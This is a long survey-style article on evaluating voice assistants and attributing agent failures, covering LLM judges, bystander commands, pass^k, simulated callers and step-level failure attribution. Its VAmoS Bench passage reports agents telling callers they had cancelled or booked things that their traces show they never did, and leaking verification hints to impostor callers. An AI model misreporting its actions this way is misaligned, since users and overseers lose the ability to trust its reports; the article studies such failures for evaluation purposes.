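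Judges can do better with a narrower question and tested instructions. Bogavelli and colleagues refined their judges using labelled examples, then compared them with two linguists on four measures. Agreement between judge and linguist was 0.78 to 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, about the same as between the two linguists. But this is little evidence that a judge with different instructions would be reliable. Repeating a judgment doesn't show that it is accurate either, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) treats consistency in models that rate recordings as evidence of stability, not accuracy.

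### When the right outcome is no action

An assistant should act on "Send the message" when its user says it and stay silent when a passer-by does. To test this, Zhang, Hu and Sun built 400 pairs of recordings for *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (2026). In one recording of each pair, the user gives a command. In the other, a different, more distant voice says the same words after a short pause.

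Step-Audio-R1.1 chose the right tool for 96% of users' commands but stayed silent for only 1% of bystanders' commands. Kimi-Audio stayed silent for 14% of bystanders' commands, the highest rate among the six models, but chose the right tool for only 53% of users' commands. Both figures are necessary because an assistant that never did anything would score 100% on bystanders' commands.

Qwen3-Omni did much better after Zhang and colleagues trained it partly on such pairs. In a separate test set, it stayed silent for 91.3% of the bystanders' commands and still chose the right tool for every command from a user. The voices were synthetic, and the test set was not designed to contain new voices or new kinds of tool, so the model might do less well in a real kitchen.

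A final-state check is weak evidence when the calendar should stay unchanged. It gives the same result whether the assistant correctly ignores a stranger or crashes. If the dentist has no opening at three thirty, an assistant that books nothing but says "Done" also passes.

*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven voice agents on calls to an imaginary bank, running each agent through 100 scenarios three times. The agents correctly handled all 33 calls in which the caller posed as a branch manager to get around the security questions, but only 13 of the 33 in which a caller who had failed the questions tried to find out which answer was wrong. An agent could refuse to touch the account and still tell the caller which detail to correct before the next attempt, and the database would look the same whether or not it did.

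To catch this, Meyer and colleagues gave an LLM judge the conversation and every tool call and result, so that the judge could compare what the agent said with what it had done. In one call, an agent said it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered another, but the trace contained only one request for a replacement and no cancellation. A cautious review of the 1,290 failed checks found at least 27 such mismatches across ten of the eleven agents. Nobody compared the judge with human graders. Meyer and colleagues recommend checking the database directly, which their own test did not do.

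### Why one run is not enough

The same assistant can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose one assistant always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has an even chance of succeeding on each attempt at any task. Both average 50%, but if each task is attempted five times, the first assistant succeeds all five times on half its tasks, while the second does so on only 0.5^5, or about 3%. The second succeeds at least once on about 97% of its tasks.

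Evaluators therefore report three figures. The average over all attempts is pass@1, the share of tasks with at least one success in k attempts is pass@k, and the chance of succeeding k times in a row is pass^k:

pass^k = (1/N) × Σ p_i^k

N is the number of tasks and p_i is the success rate on task i. Bogavelli and colleagues ran each task five times and counted an attempt as accurate only if the final state was right, the assistant kept to its rules and data, and it spoke the important values correctly. GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed 47% of attempts. It passed at least once on 71% of the tasks (pass@5), but its pass^5 was 28%. Across the 12 systems, the median gap between pass@5 and pass^5 was 44 percentage points.

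Repeating a test also shows which differences between systems are real. In the bank calls, one agent's completion rate varied by 17 points across three runs of the same 100 scenarios. The six best agents were all within 4 points of each other, so their order could easily change in another run.

### What published evaluations check

Negi and colleagues reviewed research on real-time voice agents published up to 2 October 2026. Of the 91 evaluation works, 13 checked external state or a trace of executed actions, and all 13 were among the 21 that tested task outcomes. Many of the others were about timing or turn-taking and made no claims about completed tasks.

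The survey counts only 5 of those 21 as using recordings of people, and 10 of the 13 that checked state or actions relied on a simulated caller or environment. The count of five should probably be six, since it leaves out Talk2Agent, which has almost 32 hours of human recordings. An AI assistant proposed many of the survey's classifications, and an author accepted them without a second person checking, so the survey may well contain a few other errors, though it would take many to change the overall pattern.

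To make such gaps visible, Negi and colleagues propose a reporting standard called TRG, for timing, recovery and grounded outcome:

- For timing, a report should give the delay before the assistant responds, say where the measurement starts and stops, and include the slowest responses or admit that nobody measured them. If the assistant decides when to speak, the report should also say whether it chose suitable moments.
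- For recovery, it should name the interruption or other disruption and say whether the conversation and the task were both restored. An assistant may stop talking when the user says "wait" but still send the payment.
- For the grounded outcome, it should show from outside evidence that the authorised result occurred. If no action was right, it should state the rule that made it so and use the trace to show that nothing changed.

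When several people can take part, a fourth requirement covers who may give the assistant orders or hear private information. Every result must also be reported with the languages, voices and noise in the test and the grading method.

None of the three reports that Negi and colleagues audited in detail met the standard, and none measured the state of the task after an interruption. The one that came closest used Bogavelli and colleagues' database check and reported that its system completed 57.3% of tasks. Ten more reports that the researchers picked at random also fell short. Several of those never claimed to measure task outcomes, so their falling short isn't evidence of bad work. Complying with TRG would not make an assistant better, and nobody has yet tested whether the standard changes what developers release.

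### Replacing a stage with the right answer

Even a complete report of this kind shows how often an assistant fails, but not how much each stage contributes to those failures. Reference substitution measures a stage's contribution by replacing its output with a known correct one. For example, an evaluator might give the LLM a verified transcript and keep everything else the same.

The figures below are invented. An assistant answers questions from a company's documents, and the evaluator runs the same questions under four conditions. "Correct passages" means the LLM receives the right passages regardless of the transcript.

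| Transcript | Passages | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 90% |
| Correct | From real retrieval | 78% |
| From real recognition | Correct | 84% |
| From real recognition | From real retrieval | 62% |

With everything else correct, real retrieval costs 12 points and real recognition costs 6. Together they cost 28, which is 10 more than the sum of the separate losses:

interaction = 28 − (12 + 6) = 10 points

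These 10 points come from questions that fail only when both stages are real, for example because the recogniser transcribes a surname incorrectly and the search cannot recover from the error.

Which stage appears to cause more failures depends on which one the evaluator corrects first. The real assistant succeeds 62% of the time. A correct transcript raises success to 78%, and correct passages then raise it to 90%, so recognition accounts for 16 points and retrieval for 12. If the evaluator supplies the correct passages first, success rises from 62% to 84%, and the correct transcript then raises it to 90%, so retrieval accounts for 22 points and recognition for 6.

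One way to divide the loss is to average each stage's share over the possible orders of fixing the stages. This average is called the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. Here it is (16 + 6) / 2, or 11 points, for recognition and (12 + 22) / 2, or 17, for retrieval. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) uses the same method to divide credit among parts of an LLM agent, such as planning and action. The average meets formal fairness conditions, but it hides how much the gain from fixing one stage depends on whether the other is already fixed. A developer who can improve only one stage should look at the gains from fixing that stage alone in the current assistant, which are at most 16 points for recognition and 22 for retrieval. Real improvements will usually bring less, because no recogniser or search is perfect.

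The remaining 10% of questions fail even with both references, so something else must cause these failures, perhaps the LLM's reasoning or the scoring.

### When a substitution changes nothing

A correct transcript can fail to improve the results even when recognition is poor, because a later stage may lose the information that the correction adds. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) gives an example from an investment program with no language model. One part of the program estimates whether a simulated market is rising, stagnant or in crisis, and the next generates possible returns from that estimate. The estimates were poor, but replacing them with the true market state made no detectable difference because the next part was losing most of the information. Even with the true state, it reproduced only 29% of the difference in average returns between rising and crisis markets.

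The same thing could happen in a voice assistant. If the LLM leaves the surname out of its search query, recognizing the surname correctly won't help until a developer fixes the query. Alzahrani therefore treats an improvement after a substitution as evidence that the stage matters. If there is no improvement, but a later stage could be hiding the effect, Alzahrani treats the result as unresolved. Finding out requires testing the stages in combination, as in the invented example.

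Interactions are also hard to measure precisely, because they combine the errors of all four results. If the evaluator in the example used a separate set of 100 questions for each condition, the 10-point interaction would have a standard error of about 8 points. Using the same questions in every condition, and many more of them, would reduce that error. In Alzahrani's experiment with joint repairs, interactions seemed to account for 55% of the gain, but with only six runs he could not rule out that there was no interaction.

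Published tests of voice assistants usually replace just one stage. Bao compared written questions with recognised speech, which measures how much speech recognition worsens the results of a given search method. MTVA-Bench removed the audio to test the LLM. The method is harder to apply to a full conversation, because correcting a word in the first turn can change the assistant's next question and everything the caller says afterwards. An evaluator then has to supply the correct transcript at every turn and compare whole calls.

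### Talk2Agent

*Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) varied only the voice interface, the part that turns speech into text. It started with two existing tests of agents that operate computers: OSWorld, which uses ordinary desktop programs, and WildClawBench, which uses typed commands. GPT-5.4 rewrote the instructions, including file names and paths, so that people could say them aloud, and human reviewers checked that the meaning was the same. Volunteers and paid participants would not normally dictate such text, so the scripts are harder than most requests to a smart speaker at home.

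Five people recorded each of the 351 OSWorld tasks, and ten recorded each of the 60 WildClawBench tasks. For each test, the researchers sent the output of different voice interfaces to the same text agent and scored the result with the test's original grader. The OSWorld scores below come from the human recordings, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the agent.

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Written instructions | 61.8% |
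| Audio given directly to Gemini | 58.9% |
| Transcript from GPT-4o | 58.5% |
| Transcript from Parakeet | 56.3% |
| Transcript from Whisper | 56.1% |

The agent fell 38 points short of a full score with written instructions and lost another 3 to 6 points with spoken ones. On these tasks, then, the agent's own limits lowered its score far more than mishearing did. A weaker agent, Qwen-3.5-9B, scored 41.7% from text and 36.7% from Parakeet's transcripts, about the same loss as the stronger agent's.

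The results were different on WildClawBench, where instructions are much longer and a typical recording lasts almost two minutes. The agent scored 36.4% with the rewritten script as text, 24.2% with Parakeet's transcripts and 40.8% with Gemini's. A good enough recogniser thus removed the loss, though Gemini's small lead over the script may be chance, since average scores varied by several points between runs. These runs used synthetic speech to save money, so they don't show how Gemini would have done with the ten human speakers.

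Running an agent on long tasks is slow, and its own mistakes obscure the effect of the transcript. The researchers therefore also estimated how much of each instruction survived. They divided the WildClawBench tasks into 549 separate requirements, and an LLM judged whether each one was still in the transcript. They then calculated what the original grader would award if an ideal agent did everything that remained:

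native projection = points available from the surviving requirements / points available from all the requirements

Suppose a task is to save a file as "budget" in the March folder, and the grader gives a point only if both the name and the folder are right. If the transcript omits the name, the native projection is 0. Chiba and colleagues also calculated a Shapley score, which would be 0.5 because one of the two required details survived.

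Across 500 combinations of task and interface, the native projection had a correlation of 0.47 with the agent's actual score, compared with 0.22 for word or character accuracy, but it still left most of the variation unexplained. When the researchers compared only the average scores of the ten interfaces, a simpler measure of meaning did slightly better than the native projection, at 0.92 against 0.87.

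To repair Parakeet's transcripts, an LLM corrected technical terms using files from the agent's workspace. On 50 tasks, the native projection rose from 8% to 23%, but the agent's score stayed at 23%. On 15 of these tasks, chosen beforehand because the workspace contained many relevant terms, the agent's score rose from 41% to 52%. Someone who looked only at the agent's overall score might have abandoned a useful repair, but the projection may also have exaggerated the benefit on the other 35 tasks.

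The researchers left safety tasks out of this comparison because the agent may get a better score if the recogniser loses the harmful part of an unsafe request.

### Simulated callers

Most tests of a whole call use an LLM as the caller, which makes hundreds of repeatable conversations affordable. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared such simulated users with real ones in text chats about retail orders. Changing only the LLM that played the customer raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. That difference is as large as many that such tests find between agents.

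The researchers then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the tasks with the same agent. On tasks where it had failed all five times with a simulated customer, it succeeded 31% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded only 39% of the time. Some of this is expected when tasks are chosen by their results in five runs, since a task that failed every time by bad luck will tend to do better later. This selection effect explains the fall on the moderately difficult tasks less convincingly.

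The simulated customers also predicted the agent's success less accurately for some groups than for others. The agent succeeded in 51% of chats with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success was 12 points for the first group and 20 for the second. Seshadri and colleagues used text, so accents played no part, and a spoken test with a synthetic voice could miss further differences.

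A simulated caller can also hide an agent's mistake or cause one. Cao and colleagues found runs in which the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never had a chance to carry it out. Some of these runs counted as successes. Bogavelli and colleagues reduce such errors by discarding faulty calls. Seven reviewers also listened to 50 of the team's airline conversations and found the caller realistic and faithful to its instructions in all of them, but real passengers may behave differently.

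The task itself may also be at fault. Every agent failed the same four of the 100 bank scenarios in all three runs, and the results alone can't show whether those scenarios were very hard or impossible. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a harder successor to that test, checks each new task against a program that represents the company's policy, but doesn't require that any agent has completed the task first.

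## Finding the step at which a failure began

Reference substitution can show that search causes more of an assistant's failures than speech recognition does, but it cannot explain why one caller's appointment was moved to the wrong day. To explain that, someone has to go through the trace of the call and find the step where it went wrong. Researchers call this task failure attribution, and most of their work on it concerns text-based agents, especially groups of LLMs that pass work to each other.

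### The decisive error

The usual target is the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. The test is counterfactual. Keep everything before the step, replace the step with a correct one, continue from there and see whether the run succeeds. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, τ is the original run and τ(t) is the run with step t corrected, then:

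decisive step = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0

Suppose a user asks a voice assistant to move Thursday's appointment with Dr Patel, meaning the dentist, and the recogniser writes "Dr Patell". The search ignores the spelling and returns the user's two Thursday appointments, one with the dentist and one with the cardiologist. The LLM picks the cardiologist's without asking the user which one to move, the calendar moves it, and the user discovers the mistake at the dentist's reception desk. The misspelling is the first error, but correcting it would not change the outcome, because the search would return the same two appointments. The decisive error is the LLM's choice of appointment, although the failure shows only when the user reaches the dentist.

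A judge can try to separate the first error from the decisive one by checking what the agent did afterward. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) instructs a model to find the first failure in a trace and call it the root cause only if the agent did not later resolve it.

Choosing the earliest step also affects which part of a voice assistant is held responsible for a failure. If the recogniser writes "Tuesday" for "Thursday", either a correct transcript or a later question from the LLM about the day would prevent the failure. The rule assigns the failure to the recogniser because its error came first. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule but considers only the model's own actions, so in a cascade its version could never assign a failure to the transcript. Two teams could therefore study the same failed calls and disagree about whether mishearing is the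 main cause.

### Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this task, called Who&When. It contains 184 failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer questions that often required searching the web or reading files. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The labelling took about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure.

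Identifying the agent that caused a failure is easier than identifying the step where it began, because one agent may act dozens of times. Similarly, the developer of a voice assistant might know that the LLM was at fault without knowing which of its decisions to fix.

In the original results, GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole trace at once. It found the exact step more often when it read the trace one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases. When it read the shorter traces all at once, it found the step less often than random guessing would have.

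Current methods do much better, but even the most accurate at finding the step among the 2026 results here would point a developer to the wrong one almost half the time. That method, DeFA, had an overall step accuracy of 52.7% and named the right agent in 72.3% of cases.

### Asking a model to judge the trace

Much of the improvement comes from better models. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked several models to find the step where the failure began. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 50.8% of the short traces and 35.7% of the long ones. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short traces and 28 long ones, so small differences between models mean little.

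A judge can also identify the step more accurately when it has less to read. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, built a filter called DuoTrace that learns what successful runs look like. It gives the judge the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed run, along with the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls. This raised step accuracy from 16.3% to 29.9% for GPT-5, and from 41.9% to 50.0% for CORRECT, a judging method that looks up descriptions of known errors.

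The filter can only help if the decisive error looks unusual or is next to something that does. If an LLM chooses the wrong Dr Patel from two valid matches, the error might meet neither condition.

### Following the dependencies between steps

In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a different method, DeFA, which first links the steps of a trace. Some links follow from how the system works, such as the link between a tool request and its result. An LLM adds others where a later step uses an earlier value or conclusion. The LLM then lists suspicious steps and traces where each problem came from and what it affected. Finally, it compares the candidate steps by asking whether the agent could have acted correctly at each one and whether doing so would have prevented the failure.

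One question in Who&When asked how many films appeared in both of two rankings. The system answered five, but the correct answer was six. DeFA linked three steps:

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | A web-browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings |
| 16 | Another agent used the table to compare the two top tens |
| 19 | The system gave the resulting count as its answer |

The wrong number appears at step 19, which only repeats an earlier result. The table from step 12 is correct, with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, the agent left out *Demon Slayer* and put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead. Correcting step 16 changes the answer to six, so DeFA identified it as the source of the failure, as the human experts had. If the table had been missing *Demon Slayer*, the source would have been the search at step 12.

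DeFA's accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2% when Deng and colleagues removed the links that showed how errors spread but kept the same candidate steps. With the links, the right step was among the candidates in 83.2% of the traces, so in about three traces out of ten, DeFA selected the wrong step even though the right one was among the candidates.

DeFA helps less when an approximate location is enough. It came within three steps of the correct step in 71.7% of cases, compared with 68.5% for the same model reading the whole trace at once. With another model, reading the whole trace at once did slightly better. About two-thirds of the traces have at most ten steps, so a margin of three steps in either direction covers much of the run.

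The search can start from a user's complaint. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces back from messages in which a user corrects a value or rejects an answer. The method separates the step that introduced an error from those that passed it on or made it visible, and allows several root causes. It can also identify a root cause in an action the agent should have taken but didn't. This would be useful for voice assistants, since a question the assistant never asked doesn't appear as a step in the trace. However, a silent failure may not produce a complaint until long after the call.

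### Signals inside a model

An LLM's internal activations can indicate the faulty step better than its written answer. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of small open models as they processed labelled traces. On the short traces, Qwen2.5-7B found the faulty step at most 14.3% of the time when asked, while a probe of the same model found it 47.6% of the time. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled examples. The probe also did no better than asking Claude Opus 5.

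Labelling individual steps is expensive, but developers often know which runs failed. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, a method that uses failed runs without step labels. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so SOAP learns the common patterns in a model's activations and gives a high error score to steps that fit them poorly.

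Later steps can score higher than the one that caused the trouble. A wrong order number may look normal, for example, while the error messages and retries that follow look very strange. SOAP therefore uses the model's attention weights to estimate which earlier steps each later step drew on, and passes part of the later scores back:

adjusted score = own score + γ × weighted average score of the later steps that drew on it

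Suppose a wrong order number has a score of 2, the one failed retry that depends on it has a score of 3, and γ is 0.6. The order number's adjusted score is 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8. Nothing comes after the retry, so its score stays at 3. SOAP therefore attributes the failure to the order number, which has the higher adjusted score.

SOAP found the right step in 47.6% of the short traces and 34.5% of the long ones. The adjustment added more than 8 points on the short traces but only about 1 on the long ones. SOAP still needs some labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labelled traces to choose settings such as γ. They compared SOAP with a method from *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) that learns only from successful runs. That method found the right step in 16.7% of the short traces and 10.1% of the long ones.

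Jin and colleagues trained a separate model, ReCast, on activations from labelled failures and successful runs. It scored about the same as SOAP on Who&When.

### Long traces and easier benchmarks

The short traces in Who&When have at most ten steps. The long ones average 52 and reach 130. The table shows how often each method found the exact step.

| Method | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
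| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 15–26% | 7–9% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The ranges for GPT-4o depend on whether it was given the correct answer to the question. The other results come from different test sets and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Every method did much worse on long traces, however. DeFA found the step where the failure began in 45.8% of traces with 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% of those with 33 to 130.

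A request to move one appointment might produce a trace of fewer than ten steps. The customer-service calls in SpeechGym could run up to 50 steps, and a developer would most want help finding where a failure began in calls that long.

Accuracy is far higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. *CatchBench* (2026) describes it as a set of 12,326 runs into which researchers inserted an error, so they know the step at which each failure began. DeFA found that step in 80.3% of a sample of the benchmark's text traces, and ReCast found it in 91.4% after training on other traces from the benchmark.

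These results are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on natural failures. Random guessing found the step 26% of the time on Who&When Pro, compared with 6% on the long traces of Who&When, so Who&When Pro had far fewer plausible answers to choose from. An inserted error may also be easier to spot than one the agent would make itself.

### Doubtful labels

The experts who labelled the Who&When dataset were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels and settled these by discussion. Their agreement doesn't prove that correcting the step they chose would have made the run succeed, because nobody reran it with that correction.

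In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 47 failed runs of an agent that fixes software bugs. They restarted the agent from many points in each run and measured how often it then succeeded. In one run, the agent's sixth step was a file search that led it to the wrong part of the program. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before that step and in none of the 32 from just after it.

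Four OpenAI models also read the traces and labelled the first mistake. At 66% of the steps they chose, the agent's chance of success did not drop. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each labelled a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. The human annotator was much less likely to fault successful runs, but at 5 of the 10 steps tested from that person's labels, the chance of success did not drop either.

Shen and colleagues measured whether a step made success less likely than the agent's usual behaviour would, so their result doesn't show that two-thirds of the labels were wrong by the definition in Who&When. If an assistant always picks the first Dr Patel in a list, and that is the wrong one, its chance of success is zero before it chooses. The choice therefore causes no drop, but correcting it would still make the run succeed. Their measure is better for deciding when to restart an agent, while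 the correction test in Who&When is better for deciding what to fix.

Some failures do not begin at a single step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps rather than mostly at one. In simulations, the method identified the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time, even with hundreds of restarts per run.

A run can also contain two errors that are each enough to ruin it. If the recogniser gets the day wrong and the LLM independently chooses the wrong doctor, the assistant will still move the wrong appointment if only one error is corrected. Whether the run has a decisive error then depends on how the test treats later steps. Who&When assumes that later steps are corrected too, which would make the misheard day decisive. Jin and colleagues let the system continue on its own, so it might choose the wrong doctor again. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026)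 suggest choosing the correction that reduces the failure most, but a developer would need to know about both errors.

### Replays that differ by chance

Most of these methods ask a model to predict how the run would have gone if a step had been corrected. Actually correcting the step and continuing the run would be better evidence, but results vary between attempts, so one success could be luck. The developer has to continue the run from that step many times, with and without the correction, and compare the success rates.

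Restoring the original situation is also difficult. Shen and colleagues could reproduce only 70 of the 94 runs they tried, because some programs printed different values each time.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that restored copies of a simulated environment behaved differently from the original run because the saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. They saved 24 states and continued from each with a fixed set of rules instead of an LLM. The copies behaved differently in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

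The copies all agreed with each other, so comparing them only with each other would have missed the problem. Saving the position removed every difference. The final outcomes were the same in any case, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such differences would change what an LLM does. They recommend checking that an uncorrected replay matches the original run before drawing conclusions from a corrected one.

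A replay must also restore the state of outside systems, such as the user's calendar. If a developer corrects the mistaken "Tuesday" in the transcript but doesn't move Tuesday's appointment back to its original time, the replay starts with a calendar that a correct transcript would never have produced.

### What a voice trace must store

No published work appears to test these methods on voice traces. Who&When contains text, and Who&When Pro adds images and video but not audio. *SearchAuditor* (2026) is closer to the search part of a voice assistant, with 1,243 failed searches labelled by experts, but those are long research tasks in text. The nearest equivalent for voice is the set of 91 failed *τ-Voice* calls in which people labelled the first critical error.

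Most attribution benchmarks store only each agent's output, but TraceElephant also stores the agent's input at each step. Zheng and colleagues cite it as evidence that complete traces can make attribution substantially more accurate. A voice assistant's trace would need to include more, because the evidence passes through several forms.

| What to store | What it could settle about the Dr Patel call |
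|---|---|
| The recording, with timings | Whether the user said "Thursday", and whether the system cut her off |
| The original transcript, with confidence scores | Whether the recogniser wrote "Tuesday", and how doubtful that word was |
| Everything the LLM received at each step | Whether other software had changed the transcript before the LLM acted on it |
| The search query and all results, in order | Whether the dentist's entry was missing or the LLM passed over it |
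| Every tool call and returned result | Whether the calendar rejected the change before the assistant said "Done" |
| The reply, as text and as sound | Whether the user had a chance to hear the wrong day |
| The calendar's earlier state, the model versions and their settings | Whether a corrected replay succeeds |

A speech-to-speech model may not produce a transcript of the speech it received. A developer can play it the same recording many times and count how often it acts on the wrong word. This estimates how likely a mishearing is but does not prove that one happened in the original call.

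Replaying a conversation also requires someone to answer the assistant. If the corrected assistant asks "Which Dr Patel?", the recording contains no reply, because the original assistant never asked that question. A simulated user can supply one, but the result then depends partly on how closely the simulated user resembles the real one.
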